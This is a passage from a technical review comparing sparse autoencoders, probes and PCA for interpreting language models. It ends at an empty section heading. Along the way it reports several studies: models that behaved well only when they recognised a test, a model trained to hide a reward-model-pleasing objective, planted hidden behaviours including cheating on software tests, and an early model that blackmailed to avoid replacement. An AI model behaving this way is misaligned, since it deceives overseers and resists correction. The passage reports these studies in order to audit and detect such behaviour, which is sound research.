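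More flexible methods can score higher still. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which nonlinear versions of DAS raised the score for the country of a city from 58% to 70% on Llama. The organizers warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables that the model doesn't have, much as a large probe can memorize labels. Even a linear swap can do this, as in the small network above, and a method with more freedom in choosing the transformation has more ways to do it.

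### Latents that predict errors

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE latents that predict a model's mistakes also cause them, which would make the latents useful for correcting those mistakes. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers on the latents distinguished wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715.

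Many of these latents responded to superficial features of the prompt, such as its format or the letter of the right answer. The team varied the templates and the order of the options to find such latents, then removed them. For the main intervention tests, it changed 55 of the remaining latents one at a time, setting each to zero or to its average, or increasing it by up to four standard deviations.

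When the researchers edited the selected latents in the text of the question or the options, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one changed by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. Editing the selected latents corrected only 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random ones. Across more than 41,000 interventions, edits to the selected latents turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. At the last token of the prompt, the selected latents had less effect than random ones. The direction of the effects also wasn't stable across templates or option orders.

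An adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier error detector, shows the same difference. It predicted errors slightly better than random sets of latents did (0.775 against 0.761), and editing its latents shifted the answer scores far more than editing the selected latents did. But 95.5% of its latents failed the check for superficial features, and editing them did not correct significantly more answers.

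Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that their latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context, not a general mechanism behind errors. This seems right for single latents in these two small models, but changing one latent at a time would miss errors that many latents cause together.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Simple directions have also been useful for testing a model before release. During safety tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behavior might have depended on recognizing the tests. To check this, according to the model's system card (its safety report), researchers compared activations on contrasting prompts to find directions for evaluation awareness, then suppressed those directions while the model took the tests. The model then mentioned the testing less often, and in some tests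 it misbehaved more often.

Anthropic also used SAE latents to study what had changed during training. Latents related to fake or suspicious content had become more active on the test scenarios, which fits the idea that the model had learned to recognize the tests. But researchers can find a direction for evaluation awareness without an SAE by writing prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test. Anthropic has reported related interventions in later system cards.

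The intervention changed the model's behavior, but it is unclear exactly what it suppressed. Prompts that suggest a test may also make a model more suspicious or cautious in general, so a direction based on them could include some of that caution. Suppressing that direction might then increase bad behavior even if the model's belief that it was being tested had no effect.

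## Finding concepts nobody specified

The researchers who suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew which prompts to contrast because they already suspected that the model could recognize tests. Training a probe also requires researchers to have a concept in mind, since they need labeled examples of it. A dictionary is learned without labels and provides thousands of candidate concepts, which researchers can then search for ones that are active in a puzzling case or that predict some outcome. This is the strongest argument for dictionaries, but PCA needs no labels either, so the argument also assumes that people can name latents more easily than principal components.

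### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues sort the conflicting results on SAEs by the role that the concept plays. In concept detection, steering and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a topic), the researcher supplies the concept as an input, and simple baselines have mostly outperformed SAEs. In the tasks they count as successes for SAEs, the concept is the output, as when a researcher asks which features of a headline attract clicks. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher doesn't know beforehand that the concept is relevant. They may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it attracts clicks.

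Flaws in a dictionary matter less for discovering concepts than for detecting them. Suppose a latent labeled "surprise" misses half of all surprising headlines. It is a poor detector, but it may still have given the researcher the right idea, that surprise is related to clicks. A person or a language model can then mark every headline for surprise, and the researcher can test the relationship without using the latent again.

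The division between discovering unknown concepts and working with known ones fits the published results fairly well, although well-chosen latents can also steer a model toward a known concept. Peng and colleagues accept such exceptions, and they acknowledge that someone could agree with the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. Feature dictionaries' weaker results at detecting known concepts are also not evidence that they are good at discovering unknown ones, which has to be tested against separate baselines.

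### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough comparison. The method takes a collection of texts, each with an outcome, and proposes plain statements about what predicts the outcome.

An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers. A TopK SAE trained on these vectors learns a dictionary of only 32 to 4,096 latents, which is enough because it only has to cover one collection. An L1-penalized regression then predicts the outcome from the latents, with the penalty set so that exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights. For each of these, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate the latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and generates three descriptions of the difference. The method keeps the description that best separates strongly from weakly activating texts in a sample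 of 200.

The final test uses new texts but not the latents. A smaller language model marks whether each of the 20 descriptions applies to each text. A joint regression then shows which descriptions still predict the outcome, at a significance threshold adjusted for 20 tests. A badly labeled latent will usually just produce a hypothesis that fails this test.

The researchers applied this to three collections: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy showed to randomly chosen readers, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches by Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. They compared it with three alternatives. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics, which a language model names. NLParam trains a small supervised network and uses a language model to label its units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labeled examples and to revise them when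 they fail. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20 and, in parentheses, the predictive score of all 20 together.

| Method | Headlines (AUROC) | Reviews (R²) | Speeches (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

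Of the SAE's 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. For instance, headlines that mentioned surprise attracted more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question attracted fewer. A previously published list of 300 partisan phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of the SAE method raised this to 0.74.

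Clustering probably did so badly on the headlines because both headlines in a pair describe the same article, so a topic model can find hardly any difference between them. On reviews and speeches, clustering found at least two thirds as many significant hypotheses as the SAE. The SAE beat HypoGeniC mainly by finding more distinct hypotheses, since their predictive scores were close. The comparison with language models is also dated, because in early 2025 they could process only a few examples at a time, and HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

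A hypothesis can be significant without being insightful. In the speeches, the strongest sign that a speaker was Republican was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and handled much of the procedure. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for such background variables when selecting latents.

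The study is only indirect evidence about what a network represents, because the SAE decomposed embeddings of the texts and the findings are about readers, diners and politicians. Peng and colleagues report that hypotheses based on the raw embedding coordinates were worse, so the sparse dictionary contributed something. But the main baselines included neither PCA nor ICA, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit required a dictionary larger than the embedding, or even a sparse one.

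### An audit with a known answer

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested discovery inside a network. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 unusual preferences of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded Claude for exploiting 47 of these. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. It had also learned not to reveal this objective.

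Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | A latent active on a prompt about concerning behavior | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Latents combined with prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
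| 4 | Conversation with the model only | None | more than 70 |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer so the model has to continue it. Team 3 prefilled a hidden scratchpad, and some continuations mentioned reward models.

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and inspected the latents that the sentence activated. One latent activated most strongly on the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts supplied. The researcher had started with a vague suspicion and used the dictionary to find the incriminating data.

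The teams' times are weak evidence for SAEs. The organizers had planned a single team with SAEs and split it only after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes. The other half of that team took three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more. Team 3 never used the model's weights, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data.

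Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler tool could replace Team 1's method. They used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks texts by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the one under audit, so it could not have revealed hidden knowledge. The latent may likewise have responded only because the sentence and the documents were both about AI behavior. Clustering the training data did not by itself reveal the documents.

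SAEs worked in some cases where semantic search failed. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, latents for reward-model preferences were active, although a recipe has little in common with a document about AI training. In 100 ordinary conversations, two of these latents were active on 96% and 91% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. Nothing in those conversations was about reward models, so the connection must have come from the network. Compared with Team 1's success, this is better evidence that a dictionary can reveal something about a network that the training data alone would not.

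However, the researchers already knew the answer when they found this, and they thought of examining the marker only after noticing one of the latents there. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick two latents from the 83 that were active on more than 90% of the markers, which seems feasible. A linear probe trained on the invented documents might have detected the same connection, but only an auditor who already suspected reward models would have trained one.

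### Faulty datasets and a planned rhyme

The dictionary in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment was most useful before the main comparison, when it exposed a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues looked for latents whose average activity differed greatly between harmful and harmless prompts, and one of those that best separated the two responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, but every harmful example was an instruction, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team doubted that it would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless someone had happened to read through the data.

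But a probe can reveal the same kind of fault, as Kantamneni and colleagues found when they ran one over a large collection of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages. If a probe trained to detect harm gives its highest scores to harmless instructions, something is wrong with its training data. A dictionary still has an advantage when a dataset has several faults, because it may have a latent for each one. A probe adds all the cues together, so its top passages may show only the strongest. Counting punctuation marks in the two datasets would also have revealed this particular fault.

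As Smith and colleagues point out, the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model that will use the data. A dictionary for a small public model can expose faults in data meant for a larger one, because the faults are in the texts. This makes the technique more practical, but it also means we learn little about either network when it succeeds.

Explaining how a model computes its answers is closer to the original purpose of dictionaries. Peng and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues that used a close relative of the SAE. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the second line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. When the model added 36 and 59, one latent represented a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, and another represented a final digit of 5.

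### How reliable the labels are

These discoveries all depend on describing latents correctly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the usual score for a label is the correlation between the latent's actual activity and the activity a language model predicts from the label alone.

A single automatic label is a weak basis for any claim, because labels for the same latent can differ in quality. Movva and colleagues generated ten labels for each of 20 latents in the restaurant reviews and scored each label by the F1 of its match with the latent's activity. The median F1 was 0.79 for a latent's best label and 0.53 for its worst. On new reviews, the best labels together explained 76% of the variance in ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one latent, the best label was about disputes over bills or refunds and explained 10% of the variance by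 itself, while the worst was about restaurants responding to complaints and explained almost none.

The same study proves a limit on how much a poor label can cost. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with a property and texts without it, for an outcome between 0 and 1. If $Z$ is the latent being active and $\hat Z$ is the label applying, then

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\;\le\;\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])} .$$

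Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the label. For a rare concept, the denominator is close to 1. With precision and recall of 0.79, the label could therefore be about 0.21 less predictive than the latent. In the headline data, all but one of the 15 significant effects were smaller than that. The theorem guarantees very little in such a case, so the evidence has to come from the test on new texts.

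Labels based only on the texts that activate a latent most tend to be too narrow. Movva and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to European leaders in general but gets a label about Napoleon. A label can also be too broad, in which case the latent fails to activate on texts that fit the label, as happens with absorbed latents.

Average label scores can also be misleading. Suppose that 9,900 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents each respond to a rare pair of words and have a label score of 0.9, while the other 100 are active on every token and score 0.1. The average is 0.89, but nearly all the activity on any token comes from the poorly explained latents. If each rare latent is active on one token in 10,000, the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.11. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this weighted average as well.

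Even when the labels are good, there are too many to read. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue that the main difficulty has moved from learning latents to finding the interesting ones. They had a language model label 36,864 latents of the small model SmolLM2, using the 16 passages that most strongly activated each one. They then arranged the labels on a map that users can explore from broad groups down to rare concepts. The map places latents by the wording of their labels, so a wrong label also puts a latent in the wrong place.

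### Comparisons with simpler searches

Two studies from February 2026 compare dictionaries with simpler ways of learning about a model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in behavior between two versions of a model. They gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model noted the differences between each pair of answers, and a clustering algorithm grouped the notes into general hypotheses. The other method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), passed the answers through a separate model with an SAE and selected the latents whose activation frequency differed most between the two versions.

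On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and interesting, and applied about equally often. The language model's hypotheses were more general and usually held up better on the data that had produced them. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model reported that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

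Both methods missed the planted behavior in another model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the answers the methods compared. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but their SAE pipeline used only the text of the answers.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave their tools access to the models' internals. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, using at most one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behavior. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts for the audited model, and raised success to 52–58%.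 The SAE tool helped little on any type of model.

The SAE did help in one case. On one model, conversation alone revealed a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and adding the SAE raised this to 8, though several other tools reached 14 or 15. In another case, the SAE found latents for the format of programming problems. These were a clue to the model's hidden habit of cheating on software tests, but the agent did not infer it. A stronger agent might have done better with the same latents.

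The dictionary may also have been a poor match for the task. The agent used a public SAE for Llama, whereas the teams in the earlier audit had SAEs trained on data that included the incriminating documents. A dictionary trained before a model acquires a new concept is unlikely to have a latent for it.

Simple linear directions had mixed results in *AuditBench*. One steering tool used the difference in activations between prompts that brought out confessions and ordinary prompts. It was among the two best tools with internal access on the models easiest to audit. Another tool used a direction for honesty and lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Both directions came from contrasts the researchers had specified, so neither could be used by itself to find a new concept.

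Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can reveal concepts nobody specified, without a feature dictionary. Minder and colleagues used the difference to infer what the fine-tuning data had been about. The method requires the original model but no training of its own. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it was better on average than two newer tools at describing models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so behavior that develops more gradually may be harder to find.

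Two newer tools are activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. Neither requires anyone to search a list of latents, but fluent descriptions can be false. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved performance on audits with known answers, but also found that long training could worsen some auditing results.

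### Estimating what a dictionary missed

Checking the hypotheses a method proposes doesn't show which ones it missed. Researchers can estimate what a method misses by planting known answers and testing whether it finds them, as *AuditBench* does. Movva and colleagues similarly marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then tested whether each method could recover the topics. Their SAE method found two exactly, and its versions of the other three were somewhat too broad or too narrow. BERTopic missed historical battles entirely. These results may be optimistic, because planted answers can be easier to find than natural ones.

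A dense linear model can also measure what the dictionary leaves out. Movva and colleagues predicted each outcome from the full embeddings, then from all the latents, then from the 20 selected latents, and then from the labels of those 20. On headlines, the AUROC fell by 0.08 between the embeddings and the latents, so the dictionary had lost something that mattered to readers, and a larger dictionary did not recover it. On reviews, most of the loss came from labeling, which lowered the explained variance by six percentage points. On speeches, the only loss came from keeping just 20 latents, which suggests that the dictionary contained more hypotheses than the researchers had asked for.

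The linear model can't identify the missing concepts, but it measures how much predictive information is missing and shows at which step it was lost. An auditor with no outcome to predict has no such measure, and a second dictionary trained with a different random seed might contain concepts that the first one missed.

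## Mapping the geometry of related activations

Some questions are about how related concepts fit together, such as whether a model arranges the weekdays in a circle or what distinguishes the hundreds of characters a chatbot can play. A list of latents doesn't show this, so researchers study a shape or a low-dimensional space, and usually display it with PCA.

Most such studies follow the same procedure. Researchers choose a family of inputs, such as stories about each of many emotions, and average the activations for each member so that differences between individual texts mostly cancel. They subtract the overall mean, run PCA on the averages, and name the leading components based on which members lie at each end. These components describe only the chosen inputs. Researchers need new data to find out whether an axis applies more widely, and interventions to find out whether the network uses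 it.

### How the inputs determine the components

PCA on such averages weights each kind of member in proportion to its share of the list. The result therefore depends on what the researcher chose to list as well as on the network, which determines the averages.

Suppose the characters in a list differ in two unrelated ways. Human and nonhuman characters are 4 units apart along one direction, and cheerful and gloomy characters are 3 units apart along a perpendicular direction. Each split contributes a variance of $p(1-p)D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the two groups and $p$ is the share of characters in one of them. If half of the characters are cheerful and 10% are nonhuman, the variance is 2.25 for mood and 1.44 for humanity, so PC1 is mood. If the researcher adds monsters until 30% of the characters are nonhuman, the variance for humanity rises to 3.36 and humanity becomes PC1.

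The same thing happens in real models. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week. The first principal component tracked the clock time almost perfectly, and the days formed a ring in the second and third. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) had used prompts without clock times on similar models, and the ring was often in the first two components.

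### An axis for the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how a chatbot's default character, a helpful AI assistant, relates to other characters the model can play. The team had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer adopted the role fully or only partially, still identifying its speaker as an AI. For each role, the team averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

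In all three models, PC1 had fantastical or theatrical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of the roles along PC1 was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components agreed less, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with the third component of the other two models. The team then projected each model's default answers onto the components. The answers fell only 3% of the way in from one end of the range of roles on PC1, but well inside the range on the next nine components.

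The list of inputs probably helped produce this result. At least 100 roles contributed two vectors each, one from answers that kept the AI identity and one from answers that dropped it, so the data already contained a strong contrast in how much the model resembled the Assistant. A second run with 240 character traits is somewhat reassuring because it produced a similar PC1, from "flippant" and "bitter" to "methodical" and "calm".

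The base version of Gemma, which has had no chatbot training, also produced nearly the same components when it read the chat version's answers. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the axes come from pretraining. But both versions read the same text, so the components may partly reflect differences between the answers.

For the interventions, Lu and colleagues switched from PC1 to the difference in mean activations between default answers and full role-play, which they called the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in every model, so the angle between them could be up to 45 degrees. The two directions worked about equally well, but the team recommends the difference in means because PC1 may represent something else in another model.

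Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim a human or other nonhuman identity, and steering toward it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks based on role-play. The most practical intervention, activation capping, changes an activation only when it drifts too far:

$$x'=x-\min(v\cdot x-\tau,\;0)\,v .$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it. If $\tau$ is 2, capping raises an activation at 0.5 to 2 and leaves one at 3 unchanged. Capping at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four ability tests. The team chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the figure probably overstates the effect a little.

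The axis is a coarse measure of risk. Models that had moved away from the Assistant in one turn were more likely to give a harmful answer in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon persona gave more harmful answers than the angel persona, although both are about equally far from the Assistant.

A feature dictionary, which the study didn't use, might have separated traits that the axis combines, such as claiming a human past and speaking like a mystic. A linear probe trained to distinguish default answers from role-play would probably have found a similar direction. But the researchers would have needed to think of that comparison first, and the probe could not have shown that that direction was the largest difference among the roles.

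### A map of emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, and the team averaged its activations over each emotion's stories. They also used PCA to clean the resulting emotion vectors, removing from each the leading components that together explained half the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text. This made the readings less noisy, but the main findings held without it.

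The first principal component (PC1) of the cleaned vectors explained 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second (PC2) explained 15% and separated calm emotions from intense ones. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychology study, PC1 correlated with pleasantness ratings at 0.81, and PC2 correlated with intensity ratings at 0.66. Psychologists often treat pleasantness and intensity as the two main dimensions of human emotion.

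But this map is weak evidence about Claude in particular. Sofroniew and colleagues expect a simple text-embedding model would produce much the same map from the stories, or even from the emotion words alone, and they treat it as a sanity check. The two components also leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so a map with only these two axes places them close together.

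The better evidence comes from steering with the individual emotion vectors instead of the components. Claude chose between two activities at a time, and the team converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an early version of the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail considerably more common, and adding "calm" made it less common.

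The same study shows how a probe can mislead. To test whether Claude keeps track of a speaker's emotion even when the conversation is about something else, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe to identify 15 emotions from generated dialogues of this kind. Its accuracy on held-out examples was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated the probe most strongly had hardly any emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

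Sparse dictionaries played only a small part in this study, although an early look at emotion-related features helped guide it. Sofroniew and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same two dimensions organized emotion features from SAEs. The two methods agree on the broad layout, but their agreement is less informative if almost any representation of the words would show the same layout.

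### Why a curve looks like many latents

Results from PCA and dictionaries differ much more when a family of activations lies on a curve. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centered at zero, PCA needs two components. The plane they span is well defined, but the axes within it are arbitrary, as they were for the three evenly mixed concepts.

Each SAE latent has a fixed direction, so changing its activation only moves a point toward or away from the center of the circle. Activations can't be negative, so covering the circle with perpendicular axes takes four latents, usually with two active at once. On a circle of radius 1, reaching a point halfway between two axes takes a total activation of 1.41 from those two latents, but only 1 from a single latent that points directly at it. An L1 penalty on total activation therefore favors many latents that point to different parts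 of the circle.

A limit on the number of active latents has the same effect. If only one can be active at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, ten leave 3%, and twenty leave less than 1%. A larger dictionary can therefore have more latents for the same circle, so counting latents doesn't reveal how many concepts there are.

Engels and colleagues used this to search for curves. If many latents cover the same plane, neighboring ones have similar directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity. For each group, they reconstructed activations from its latents alone and ran PCA on the result. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in circular order. The circle was usually in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active.

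The search was therefore unsupervised, although people had to recognize the circles. The dictionary isolated a few related latents from thousands, and PCA then showed their arrangement. PCA on all the activations would probably have missed the weekday circle, since weekdays account for very little of the variance in ordinary text.

A probe for "Monday" would find one direction and reveal nothing about the order of the days. A regression that predicts the number of the day, from 1 to 7, would do badly, because the seventh day is next to the first on a circle. For seven evenly spaced points its $R^2$ is only 0.66, even though the position identifies the day exactly. To get around this, Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe", which predicts two numbers for day $d$:

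$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\;\sin(2\pi d/7)\big).$$

But a researcher has to suspect a circle before training such a probe.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

A model that represents the days of the week in a circle may not be able to use the circle to calculate. Engels and colleagues asked models which day falls a given number of days after another. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly despite having a circle, while Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29.

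In Mistral and Llama, the team moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane from the SAE also transferred to other layers better than the circular probe. The probe had a slightly larger effect at layer 8 of Mistral, where both came from, but almost none at layer 6, where the SAE's plane still worked.

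Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly toward Sunday and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, but Gupta and colleagues later found evidence against this. Adding a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size.

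The intervention was more decisive. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the ring, which changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02. A step of the same size outside the ring's plane, along the main difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours.

In about 33,000 web excerpts, activations for the same day of the week were scattered so widely across the plane that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. When the team replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell by about two thirds and left seven clear clusters.

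Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle. They also measured how strongly small changes at an early layer affected later ones, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day. The sensitivity evidence is less certain, because the model's tendency to output weekday names explains much of the pattern. The study covers only one family, and weekdays are already discrete.

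If the conclusion is right, a dictionary with one latent per day would describe the weekdays better than a smooth curve. PCA would still show the order of the days, but the order alone may not mean much. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work showing that such circles can arise from correlations in the training data, and that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

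### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a continuous curve. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a task that requires tracking how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit. They rewrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, so they knew the correct count at every token.

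A linear regression on the activations after the first layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A linear regression can predict position along a curve just as well, so this result does not show that the network represents the count along a straight line. For points spread evenly along a half circle, for example, a linear regression predicts the angle with an $R^2$ of 0.986.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve. In a dictionary trained on the same model, ten features responded to the count, each covering a section of the curve that overlapped with the next. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and the next between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative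 strengths indicated the position between them. A reconstruction from these ten features alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

The curve's ripples alone are weak evidence, since PCA produces ripples from almost any smoothly ordered data. The interventions are more convincing. Deleting the leading components of the averages clearly harmed Claude's predictions only where a line break came next. The team also took a line with 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42, and added the average for a different count. Making this swap in just the six components changed whether Claude predicted a line break.

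A curve allows a comparison that a straight line doesn't. Suppose the network represents the count $c$ and the line width $w$ as angles on a circle. A linear map can rotate one of them by a small angle $\epsilon$, and the inner product is then

$$\cos(w-c-\epsilon),$$

which is largest when $c=w-\epsilon$, shortly before the end of the line. If both were single numbers along a line, their product $c\,w$ would simply keep growing with $c$ and give no signal at the right moment. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, that perform such a rotation on the real curve. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters are left.

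The researchers had first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They started with regressions onto a single number and did not realize that the model represents the line width separately from the count, or that it does so only at line breaks. They learned which quantities to look for from the dictionary features. This is good evidence that a dictionary can help even when simpler tools give the better final description.

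At first, dozens of the features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks when the researchers read the texts that activated them most. Only tests on text with known widths made the differences clear. Gurnee and colleagues describe the many pieces as a "complexity tax" on the explanation, which the curve reduced. They found similar pieces in dictionaries of different sizes, so the division wasn't arbitrary in this case, although some features also split according to line width.

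### Three methods on the same activations

These studies mostly used each method for a different step. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a small exploratory study, applied a probe, PCA and an SAE to the same activations from Gemma 3 4B. The 85 prompts came from 17 philosophical cases, such as a shape that is both a square and a circle. Each case had four versions of the puzzling statement and one coherent statement on the same topic. Lee saved the activation at the last token of every prompt.

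A linear probe distinguished coherent from puzzling statements best at layer 18, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.50. Lee kept the five statements from each case together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing cases. Classifiers that used only the words or the length of the prompt scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

PCA showed no such separation. At layer 12, the first two components held 94% of the variance, but the types of statement overlapped. The first component had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activation vector. The probe still scored 0.69 at the same layer, so a researcher who looked only at the PCA plot might have missed a difference in how the model represents the statements.

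Lee applied the SAE only at layer 12, where it produced candidate latents but no clear answer. Some of the latents that differed most between types of statement also varied with the length of the activation vector. One of the more selective latents was active on 3 of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on no other prompts. If a latent is active on three prompts picked at random from the 85, all three will be paradoxes about 5% of the time. With 16,384 latents, a few like this could easily turn up by chance.

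The probe and SAE results are both consistent with the activations containing some information about coherence, but the SAE result is too weak to confirm this. The PCA result neither supports nor contradicts it, because the first two components can miss such a difference. Every coherent statement was also a control written to accompany a puzzle, so even the probe may have detected something about how Lee wrote the controls rather than coherence. Lee didn't intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the model uses any of these directions when it judges a statement.

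## Costs, monitoring and audits in AI laboratories

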